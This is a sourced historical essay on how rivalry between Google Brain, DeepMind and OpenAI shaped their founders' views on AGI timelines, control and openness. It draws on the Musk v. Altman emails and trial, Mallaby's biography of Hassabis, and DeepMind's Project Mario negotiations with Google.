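# How competition between Google Brain, DeepMind and OpenAI shaped their views of transformative AI

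## What were the three labs, and what did each believe about transformative AI?

DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI are three artificial intelligence labs that opened between 2010 and 2015. Google started Brain itself, bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged the two in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later made the chatbot ChatGPT. People at all three had to decide how seriously to take the idea that machines might soon match human intelligence, while the labs hired from one another, read one another's papers and eventually sold competing products. Knowing what they believed before this rivalry began helps show whether it changed their beliefs or only their pace.

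Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at human level or better, but the labs define it differently. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 2023 TIME profile of Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped to popularise the term, describes it as an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. OpenAI's definition covers only economically valuable work and requires AI to outperform humans, while the one in Legg's profile covers practically all cognitive tasks, paid or not, but only requires AI to match humans. A system that did most jobs better than people might therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not the other, because it lacked some skill that nobody pays for. This means two executives who predict different years for AGI may not disagree about the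 technology.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution, whether or not it counts as AGI. A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. Engineers often count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

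A long-term view of AI includes answers to at least four questions: when AGI will come, by what technical route, who should control it, and how cautiously to release systems along the way. Each answer can change separately. For example, an executive who watches a competitor's product succeed may decide to release faster without changing his estimate of when AGI will come.

### Origins and owners

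Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009. The next year they founded DeepMind in London with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Hassabis, who became chief executive, had been a chess prodigy and a video game entrepreneur and held a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. DeepMind initially raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from the investor Peter Thiel, according to the 1843 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*.

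Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by late 2012 because it had become too expensive and, in his eyes, too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis. The reviewer thinks Hassabis sold to Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough compute. Google paid $600 million in January 2014, according to 1843. In the Fortune article *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I*, Kahn (2020) gives a reported price of $650 million and adds that DeepMind had no product or revenue at the time.

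Google Brain began in 2011 inside X, Google's unit for speculative projects, and never had to raise money. Greg Corrado founded the team with Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist. In *Lessons in practical machine intelligence*, Corrado recalls a three-person effort to train neural networks (software loosely modelled on the brain that learns from examples) at large scale. In its best-known early experiment, the team linked 16,000 processors into one network and fed it thumbnail images from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to recognise cats without being told what a cat looks like. According to X's *Brain* page, the team concluded from this that enough data could make learning algorithms useful in everyday products, and it moved into Google proper in late 2012.

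OpenAI, the last of the three labs to form, announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a nonprofit research company (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk of Tesla. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, who came from Google Brain, was research director. Donors had committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Musk put in $38 million in the first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In 2019 OpenAI added a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it.

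DeepMind and its competitor OpenAI shared some backers. Thiel gave money to both, and Musk invested early in DeepMind before he helped start OpenAI.

Google, meanwhile, was paying for two labs that had good reason to compete for researchers, compute and credit. Kahn remarked in 2020 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, sponsored two separate organisations working largely on advanced AI, and it kept them apart until April 2023. That arrangement is the best evidence of internal competition in these early years, because the labs' public writing focuses on cooperation. DeepMind appears almost as a customer in Dean's (2017) *The Google Brain Team*, a review of the previous year's work. Dean names DeepMind among the organisations that had adopted TensorFlow, Brain's free software for building neural networks, and points out that Brain had helped to specify the chips that AlphaGo, DeepMind's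 program for the board game Go, used in its match against the champion Lee Sedol.

### When AGI would come, and by what route

Legg had the most definite early timeline. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. Twelve years later he told TIME that he had first arrived at 2028 as a young software engineer, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and had not changed his mind. The forecast was his own and not company policy, but he was DeepMind's chief scientist and used to raise the prospect of AGI with job applicants to see how they reacted. His forecast predates OpenAI, so rivalry with OpenAI cannot have caused it.

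OpenAI's founders did not give a date for human-level AI or make a forecast that could be checked. In 2015 they wrote that AI's history of surprises made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Their example was chess. People had once expected that solving it would reveal the secret of intelligence, but it turned out to need little more than a search through a huge number of moves. The 2018 Charter describes the timeline as uncertain. In 2019, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that it was reasonable "to start taking AGI seriously" but hard to know how far off it was. Sutskever added, speaking for himself, that AGI might arrive on a timescale relevant to his lifetime.

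OpenAI gave the goal of building AGI more prominence as it grew. In 2015, its founders wrote of "human-level AI" as a distant possibility that called for a trustworthy institution. By the time it had 60 staff, OpenAI stated on its mission page that its purpose was to build safe AGI, "the most significant technology ever created by humans". DeepMind's leaders had been as blunt from the start. Hassabis compared the company to the Apollo programme in a 2015 talk reported by IBTimes UK, and said its mission was to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else".

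Brain used different language in public. Its mission, on a Google page from about 2017, was to "make machines intelligent and improve people's lives". Neither that page nor *The Google Brain Team's Approach to Research* (Dean, 2017), a post about how the team worked, uses the term AGI. Researchers set their own agendas and chose how much to work on products. Dean's evidence of progress was practical. A new translation system had closed the gap between Google's old one and human translators by up to 85 percent for some language pairs, and a program for detecting diabetic eye disease performed on a par with board-certified ophthalmologists. Brain's staff did think about the long term, and Dean's slides, *Large-Scale Deep Learning With TensorFlow*, describe a team for "long term artificial intelligence research". But Brain published no timeline or plan for reaching AGI.

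Some of Brain's several hundred people plainly had larger hopes than its mission page expressed. Ng had given up a childhood dream of building machines that think like people, but returned to it in 2006 when he came across the theory that human intelligence comes from a single learning algorithm. History of Data Science's *Google Brain*, a minor source, traces the 2011 project to that change of mind. Sutskever worked at Brain until he left to help found OpenAI, whose purpose was to build AGI. Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, told Kahn that all three labs had researchers who truly wanted AGI, while the companies funding them cared mostly about better narrow tools.

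DeepMind had the most distinctive early view of how to build transformative AI. Hassabis believed that the workings of the human brain could guide the design of a general learner, and the company tested its ideas on games. Its main method, deep reinforcement learning, trains a neural network by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and adjusts itself to score higher. Google DeepMind cites DQN as an early success. This program learned 49 Atari games from the raw pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. It appealed to people pursuing AGI because the same method was used for every game.

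In 2015, OpenAI's founders named deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) but committed themselves to little else. By the end of the decade, they more clearly favored scale. Altman said in 2019 that enlarging the biggest models OpenAI could train "keeps letting us solve seemingly impossible tasks". Even in games, DeepMind's specialty, OpenAI relied on large amounts of training. The five programs it built for the video game Dota 2 accumulated the equivalent of 45,000 human years of play in ten months. Kahn describes two tribes within deep learning, one focused on better algorithms and the other on size, and places OpenAI firmly in the second. He also found few outside researchers who agreed with OpenAI.

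Brain had not declared AGI as a goal or set out a route to it. Its researchers nevertheless invented the Transformer in 2017, the neural network design on which almost all large language models are now based.

### Who should control it, and what to release

Hassabis hoped that the best researchers would gather in one team and make AGI safe before anyone else had it. People compared this plan, known as the singleton scenario, to the Manhattan Project. The evidence for it comes more from Mallaby's biography than from anything DeepMind published. DeepMind formed an ethics board after its sale to Google but disclosed little about it publicly. When The Guardian asked in January 2016 whether details would follow, Hassabis said that the board was internal and its discussions confidential.

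OpenAI's founders wanted AI to be spread as widely and evenly as possible, and they thought an institution without shareholders could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. But OpenAI also argued on its early mission page that it had to be at the forefront of the field to influence the conditions under which AGI arrives. That reasoning gives a lab a motive to race even if it distrusts races. OpenAI's leaders saw the problem, and in the Charter they promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. The promise would typically take effect when the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

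In 2011, before OpenAI existed, Legg suggested that an arms race might follow if large companies or governments began to panic in secret about AGI. Brain's leaders said almost nothing in public about who should control AGI, and in practice Google owned whatever the team built.

In these years "release" meant papers and code more than public products, and the labs differed less on this than their later quarrels suggest. Brain's researchers published freely, gave away TensorFlow and put their methods into Google Translate and Google Photos. Its researchers also wrote a 2016 paper on concrete problems in AI safety with researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. In an online question session reported in ACS's *Why AI needs diversity*, Dean said he was not worried about an "AI apocalypse", though he did have concerns about safety and policy. DeepMind's staff did not take orders for products,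 but they collaborated with Google when their research proved useful to it. In 2017, Google gave its voice assistant a voice built by DeepMind.

OpenAI's position on publishing changed fastest. In 2015 its founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. On its early mission page, OpenAI already said that in the long term it would create formal ways to keep technology private where safety required it. By the time of its 2018 Charter, it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication. Either a fear of misuse or a wish to stay ahead would explain the shift, and the wording is compatible with both.

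### What the evidence can bear

Official documents are dated, so they are useful for tracing what changed and when. But they also serve as advertising to recruits, donors and others, and their owners can edit them. On the day OpenAI launched, Conn (2015) reproduced its press release in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. That copy calls for AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", while the version on OpenAI's website today ends at "as possible". The missing "safely" bears directly on how cautious the founders were, and Conn's copy is the better evidence because it was made on the day.

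Private papers are more candid, but they are public mostly because Musk sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission. His lawyers obtained the founders' emails and Brockman's journals. The Next Web quotes an entry in which Brockman asks himself what will take him to $1 billion, and another in which he calls his public commitment to the nonprofit "a lie". OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's side had picked these lines out of hundreds of pages of self-doubt and reflection. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) contains longer extracts, which the company also selected.

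The trial did not settle whose selection was fairer. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), written after two weeks of testimony, found no decisive document and reported that the case depended on whom to believe. In May 2026 the jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so, as Michigan Public (2026) notes, it never considered whether the founders had betrayed their mission.

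Leaked memos have a different weakness, which is that both the writer and the leaker have a purpose. A chief executive who writes to staff about a competitor usually wants them to work harder, so he has reason to exaggerate the threat.

The richest source on DeepMind is Mallaby's biography, which draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Mallaby also interviewed rivals and an estranged co-founder, according to *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*, a promotional page from the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank that employs him. The LessWrong reviewer judged most of the book carefully researched, apart from slips such as a wrong name for an Oxford institute. The timing is a bigger problem, because Mallaby proposed the book in the week ChatGPT went viral, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity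 Machine'* (2026). Hassabis was therefore describing his early hopes for a single project after he knew that a competitor had publicly overtaken him. The 1843 article is free of that hindsight, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed for it, and most of its 25 sources spoke anonymously.

Legg says he has expected AGI around 2028 ever since he was a young engineer. We have only his word for the first decade, but the prediction has been in print since 2011. Few of the other recollections about these labs can be checked against a dated document.

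## Why was OpenAI founded as a rival to Google and DeepMind?

Musk and Altman founded OpenAI largely because they did not want Google to build AGI first, as they told each other in emails at the time. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) also reports that they wanted to reach AGI before Google and Hassabis did. They also argued that a second lab would make the world safer. Hassabis objected to part of this argument within a month of the launch, and Sutskever and Musk largely conceded his point in private.

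### Hassabis's plan for a single project

Hassabis hoped to make AGI safe within one trusted team. In passages quoted in the LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person). This vision combined the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico with the hidden space station in *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel Hassabis loved. It came up in conversation from time to time, so it sounds more like a lasting hope than a funded programme.

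Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2025 that Hassabis planned to use Google's resources to reach AGI first and then work on safeguards while ahead. The plan was attractive because a developer far ahead of everyone else can stop when a system looks dangerous, study it, and carry on when satisfied. If a competitor is only a few months behind, every pause reduces the lead. But Kokotajlo's account is weak evidence of what Hassabis intended, because he based it on the leaked emails, in which OpenAI's founders describe what they feared from Hassabis.

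The plan could work only if no other serious group formed and outsiders trusted whoever ran the project, but Musk did not trust Hassabis. He had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, and he turned against Hassabis when DeepMind chose Google. According to Mallaby, Musk began calling Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Mallaby thinks Musk wanted nobody to build AI if he could not build it himself. The timing fits this unflattering explanation, but Mallaby is a biographer who spent many hours with Hassabis, which may have influenced his view.

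### Musk's dispute with Larry Page

Musk traces OpenAI to a different quarrel, with Google's co-founder Larry Page. He testified in April 2026 that his worries crystallised in a 2015 conversation in which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia (Fortune, 2026). Musk thought Page was not taking the risks seriously. By Musk's account, Page then called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over the digital life-forms of the future. Musk told the jury that this remark was "the reason OpenAI exists".

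Philosophers mostly use the word speciesism about animals, for the view that a creature's interests count for less simply because it is not human. Applied to machines, the charge implies that if a digital mind can matter as much as a human one, a future in which machines replace people need not be worse than one in which people survive. Musk thought such a future would be a catastrophe. The two men disagreed mainly about whether the outcome was bad, and only secondarily about how likely it was, so better safety research could not have settled the dispute. The disagreement also gave Musk a reason to care who owned the leading lab, since an owner who does not mind humanity's replacement has less reason to fund efforts to prevent it.

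Musk's quarrel with Page has limits as an explanation of why OpenAI was founded. The account comes from Musk, who gave it more than ten years later while testifying in a lawsuit he had brought. His hostility to Hassabis went back to 2014. Altman first proposed the lab, in an email that does not mention Page or the value of digital minds. The quarrel probably explains why Musk funded the lab and felt it was urgent better than it explains where the idea came from.

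### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Mallaby writes that the two men listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard in a double-cross. Both later gave money to OpenAI. Mallaby writes that, for people who believed in a single AI project, OpenAI's founding was like the biblical Fall.

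Nando de Freitas, a senior DeepMind researcher who had reported to Hassabis, made a similar complaint in 2024, when the first batch of emails came out. He called most of what the founders had written about DeepMind "absolute rubbish" and said they had abused its openness, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said DeepMind's staff were simply scientists trying to figure out intelligence and do good with it.

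Musk did not get the idea of a competitor from the SpaceX meeting. Altman had pitched his lab to him in May, and on 24 June Musk agreed to a full outline that gave him a seat on its governing board. But about two months after agreeing to help govern a rival, he attended a private discussion of DeepMind's plans. If he kept that agreement to himself, Hassabis had good reason to feel deceived. It is less clear whether Musk learned anything useful at the meeting. In *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Hayden Field of The Verge summarises Musk's surviving exchanges with Altman from that October and November. They deal with money, governance, pay and a name, and Field lists nothing in them that looks like a DeepMind technical plan.

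### Altman's proposal and Musk's billion dollars

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", and believed he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. He suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology for the world, while the staff earned what they might at a successful start-up. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces Altman's email from the court record.

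Altman had used the same comparison for his plan that people used for Hassabis's. Both men wanted to gather the best scientists in one place before anyone else did. They disagreed about who should be in charge and what should happen to the result.

Altman's outline of 24 June answered both questions, at least on paper. The full text is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation posted on LessWrong. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which Altman called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. It would start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and where it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk wrote back,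 "Agree on all." Neither of them remarked that letting five wealthy men decide how to use the first AGI would also leave control fairly concentrated.

In October Altman proposed a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned to write a similar rule into the bylaws. Musk called governance critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. He also doubted the legal form, and wrote on 20 November that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI published that email in December 2024 to show that he had questioned the nonprofit from the start (OpenAI, 2024).

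Musk was thinking about DeepMind even when he suggested a name for OpenAI. He first proposed "Freemind" (trial Exhibit 12), for digital intelligence freely available to all, which he described as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In the same exchange he said that if AI really was perhaps the biggest near-term existential threat, his actions should follow his belief, even if he spent less time on SpaceX and Tesla.

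On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft announcement and said he hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group, collaborate widely and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company. Musk liked the draft but thought the planned figure of $100 million was too small. He replied that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not provide.

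The founders based the $1 billion figure on their competitors' budgets and had no estimate of what AGI would cost. They did not receive the full amount. In its first response to Musk's lawsuit, in March 2024, OpenAI (2024) said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Musk testified that his contribution of about $38 million consisted of quarterly donations and office rent, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

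On 8 December Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of the press release's opening paragraphs. Musk said the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. Both drafts describe spreading AI technology "as broadly as possible", but neither includes the word "safely", which appears in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the launch-day release. If that copy is accurate, the founders added the word in the last three days before launch.

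### The contest for researchers

On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. He told Musk that DeepMind's people had been "literally cornering people" at NIPS, the field's main annual conference, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk first asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes. Altman confirmed within the hour that he had, and OpenAI announced its launch at 1:30 that afternoon.

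The founders had first offered each team member $175,000. The day after the launch, they raised every salary by $100,000 and asked for a personal promise to ignore all counteroffers, as Brockman recalled in an email two months later. OpenAI had increased its spending within a day in response to reported offers from DeepMind. Altman had only "got word" of these offers, and the emails do not show whether DeepMind made them.

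There is better evidence that Google tried to keep Sutskever. In a 2025 deposition, Musk called him the most crucial recruit and said Sutskever went back and forth several times while Page, Google's other co-founder Sergey Brin and Hassabis did everything they could to keep him. Musk also testified that Page stopped speaking to him when Sutskever left. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes the testimony. Brockman also mentioned "the numbers they threw at Ilya" in February 2016, when he was worried about what Google might offer the next person.

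That next person was Ian Goodfellow, whom Brockman considered the best researcher at Google Brain. Google was paying Goodfellow $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. OpenAI's standard offer to new staff was $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus, which they could take in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock. By Brockman's figures, Facebook was the highest bidder. It was paying one engineer $800,000 and had verbally offered the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million. DeepMind, the lab that most worried OpenAI's founders, had offered another co-founder, John Schulman, $250,000, which was less than OpenAI's founding team earned after the rise.

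Musk told Brockman to go higher. He wrote on 22 February that OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind" unless it hired the very best researchers, and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

### How close did the founders think DeepMind was?

Three days before that email, on 19 February 2016, Musk wrote that the probability of DeepMind creating "a deep mind", which he feared, was rising every year. He thought it might not pass 50 percent in two to three years, but would likely pass 10 percent. He did not define "a deep mind", though he clearly meant something like AGI.

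Musk's guess of 10 percent was less wild than it sounds, because Legg's 2011 forecast had given the same odds for 2018, though for the whole field rather than one company. Musk added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, so his figure was a planning assumption deliberately shaped by fear of a rival. He immediately concluded that OpenAI needed a high sense of urgency and a significant result within six to nine months, to show key researchers that it was "for real".

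Sutskever disagreed with Musk about the technology. Musk had written that the main puzzle was getting machines to form concepts, and that linking many deep networks together was probably a large part of the answer. Sutskever replied that solving concepts would not be enough. Researchers also had to work out how a system could learn without labelled examples, transfer what it learned between tasks, and keep learning throughout its life, and they were doing "pretty badly with language". "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas," he wrote. He thought powerful ideas came from top people, and that massive computer clusters helped but mattered less. He still accepted Musk's deadline for a respectable result because he thought the people OpenAI already had were very good.

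By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about the importance of computing power. He told Musk that what mattered was the size and speed of experiments. His evidence came partly from OpenAI's work on Dota 2, where adding machines kept improving the program, and partly from Google Brain. He argued that Brain had produced impressive results over the previous year because it had ten to a hundred times more GPUs (the graphics chips used to train neural networks) than anyone else. He estimated that Brain had about 100,000. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000. He still believed that key ideas were missing, but now expected people to find them once they had enough hardware.

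In July 2017, he also made a private forecast far bolder than anything OpenAI published. He wrote that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough compute for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He expected finding that algorithm to take two to four years more, which puts AGI as early as 2023 to 2025. The cost of the hardware this would require helped start the dispute over who would control OpenAI.

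### Did a second lab make the world safer?

The founders never set out their case in one place, but it is easy to reconstruct from the emails. They believed that AGI was inevitable and that Google would control it unless someone intervened. They considered control in so few hands dangerous, and concluded that a second lab committed to sharing the benefits would make the world safer.

Altman asserted, without argument, that AGI was unstoppable. His own email gives a reason for doubt. He thought that recruiting many of about 50 people would be enough for a serious attempt, and if the field depends so heavily on a few dozen people, they might be able to slow it down. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable, but the LessWrong reviewer objects that hostile states have agreed to limit nuclear weapons, so cooperation between AI developers cannot be ruled out in advance. Even if nobody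 could prevent AGI, a new lab could bring it forward, losing years that might have gone into safety work.

The claim about Google was stronger, at least as a description of 2015. AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that Google then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", and that he wanted a "counterpoint" to it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no reason to help Musk, who was suing his company, but he agreed in his deposition that Google was by far the dominant player in machine learning at the time. This does not mean Google would have reached AGI first. If ideas were what was missing, as Sutskever believed in early 2016, Google's money and computers gave it a smaller advantage than Musk supposed.

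The founders did not clearly separate two fears about concentrated control. One was about particular people. Page seemed not to mind if machines replaced humanity, and they suspected Hassabis of wanting to rule. A better owner would have resolved that fear. The other was about anyone holding so much power, and it applied to Musk as much as to Hassabis. Sutskever pointed this out in September 2017, during the dispute over control of OpenAI. He wrote that Musk feared Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", that the rest of them feared this too, and that it therefore made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself.

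There is little evidence that Hassabis wanted this. The founders inferred it from his single-project plan and their dislike of DeepMind's "philosophy", and none of his published emails support it. But the fear persisted. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down", but Musk doubted that he could do so.

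The points above do not by themselves show that a second lab would reduce the danger. In March 2016, Brockman gave a reason why it would, in answers he drafted for a fact-checker at Wired. On his view, wide access to AI is a form of protection because many agents with roughly the same capabilities can keep any one bad actor in check.

Hassabis had already challenged the case for open-source AI in an email to Musk on 2 January 2016, responding to interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised it. He wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous" and might increase the risk to the world. He linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a December 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. OpenAI and the LessWrong compilation published this email without the sender's name, but the trial exhibit,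 reprinted by Internal Tech Emails (2026), identifies him.

Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever summarised the blog post's argument within the hour. It concerns a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming abilities so fast that nobody has time to respond. If a safe AI is also harder to build than an unsafe one, and OpenAI has published everything, an unscrupulous group with a great deal of hardware could copy its methods, skip the safety work and finish first. The others would have no time to restrain it, so Brockman's balance would fail. The balance might hold if capabilities grew slowly enough for several developers to keep pace. The disagreement therefore depends largely on the speed of takeoff, about which nobody in 2016 had much evidence.

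Open publication had another drawback for a lab meant to counterbalance Google. Google had far more hardware, by the founders' own account, so it could use the ideas in OpenAI's papers on a larger scale.

Sutskever did not dispute the argument. He wrote that it would make sense for OpenAI to be less open as it came closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and perhaps the medium term, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

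Brockman warned in his draft for Wired that giving research away might not be the best approach in the longer term, for example if a technology was dangerous. He did not mention that openness helped OpenAI compete for staff with companies that paid far more.

Sutskever's answer deals with Hassabis's objection, but a lab that keeps its most powerful methods to itself no longer spreads control of AI. It promises to share the benefits, and the public has to trust it to keep that promise, as Hassabis's plan also required. The founders' case then rests on the claim that two labs with private AGI programmes are safer than one, or that OpenAI's leaders would use such power better than Google's. The second claim may be true, but any founder is likely to believe the same about their own lab.

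Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, testified in court in 2026 that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner take all" struggle was itself a threat to humanity. Musk's lawyers had hired him, at $5,000 an hour, but his testimony also weakens the case for Musk's original plan of creating a second lab to compete with Google. If the winner takes everything, adding a competitor may change who wins, but it leaves power just as concentrated and gives each side a reason to hurry.

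The lawyers at the trial argued instead about whether Musk had been sincere. William Savitt, for OpenAI, told jurors that Musk's ultimate concern was winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Rich Stanton, who read the released documents for PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case*, thought Musk had seemed sincere about the nonprofit mission at the time. They could both be right, because someone who believed a Google victory would be a disaster for humanity would also want to beat Google. The emails from 2015 and 2016 would read much the same whichever motive came first.

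Musk no longer claims that the plan worked. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he told the editor of The Economist in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total grip on AI, and that this had sped up the race. He cited Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded because, he said, they had lost trust in Altman. Musk owns xAI and so gains from criticising OpenAI, but here he was also criticising his own decision. The example also shows a weakness in Altman's reasoning of May 2015, because anyone who distrusts the leading lab can decide that somebody else should get there first, as Musk did again when he started xAI in 2023. He still believes that rivals can keep one another honest, and in the same interview he suggested that leading labs should have a week or two to examine one another's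 models before release.

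## Why did plans for independent control of AGI fail at both labs?

In 2017 the leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI were trying to keep an ordinary company from controlling AGI. DeepMind's leaders wanted independence from Google, and OpenAI's founders had promised that a nonprofit would own whatever they built. DeepMind's talks with Google ended without an agreement. OpenAI's founders decided they needed investors' money and fell out with Musk over who would be in charge. In 2019 they set up a company that could accept investment.

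### Project Mario

Project Mario was DeepMind's attempt to negotiate its way out of Google's control. Mallaby describes it in his biography of Hassabis, and the magazine Colossus published the relevant excerpt.

DeepMind's leaders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, either side would have needed two of the independents to outvote the other. An owner can normally appoint and remove all of a company's directors, but under this proposal Alphabet would have had to persuade outsiders before it could, for example, order DeepMind to release a system that DeepMind's own people thought dangerous. How well the board limited Alphabet's control would have depended on who chose the independents and who could dismiss them.

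In 2016 DeepMind's plan for independent control got as far as a term sheet, a short outline of a deal that is written before the contract and usually leaves both sides free to walk away. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, objected that AI was central to Google's products.

Pichai's objection is hard to answer with a better-designed board. DeepMind could have offered to license its work to Google, but Google would then have relied on a supplier whose board it could not control for a technology it expected to put into everything it sold. However, Google already had Brain, which had far more computing power than DeepMind and worked directly on products, so it could probably have kept its products going without owning DeepMind. Google would have found it harder to accept that a competitor might end up with the best work of a lab it had paid for.

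DeepMind's leaders also planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, including $1 billion from Reid Hoffman, who had attended the SpaceX meeting and also gave money to OpenAI. In a January 2018 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, put DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they had since grown to about $500 million a year. At that rate, $5 billion would have covered ten years of expenses, excluding compute and assuming no further growth.

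Google supplied DeepMind's computers. Sutskever told Musk in July 2017 that DeepMind had rented 5,000 GPUs from Brain for AlphaGo, and that Brain's experiments apparently used up everyone's quotas at DeepMind. Sutskever worked at a competitor and may have been repeating gossip. If he was right, DeepMind had a good reason to want its own budget, but it would have lost its main source of chips by leaving Google.

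In June 2017 DeepMind's leaders announced the plan to their staff, although Google had not yet accepted it. Google replied with a draft of the agreement marked with its own deletions and additions. The announcement may have put some pressure on Google, since disappointed researchers could leave, but Google still owned the company. The outside money was no use unless Google agreed to share or sell what it had bought in 2014. If the founders had resigned and started again, they would have had to leave behind DeepMind's code and its access to Google's chips. The talks ended and DeepMind stayed inside Google.

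Hassabis later came to think that influence from inside a company matters more than its legal structure. That conclusion is convenient for him, since he failed to change the structure and went on to run Google's merged AI lab. He may also have learned it from the negotiation, in which three years of goodwill and a term sheet did little to secure independence once the owner decided that it needed DeepMind's technology.

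### Why OpenAI's founders gave up on donations

OpenAI had no parent company in 2016, but it already faced a choice between cheap computing and independence. That September, Altman sent Musk the terms of a deal in which Microsoft would supply $60 million of computing over three years for $10 million, and OpenAI would test Microsoft's software tools and promote them to other developers. Musk replied that the terms made him feel "nauseous". He wanted Microsoft to donate spare computing time without a contract. Altman said his team wanted more certainty that the machines would be available. Within days Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could end the deal at any time.

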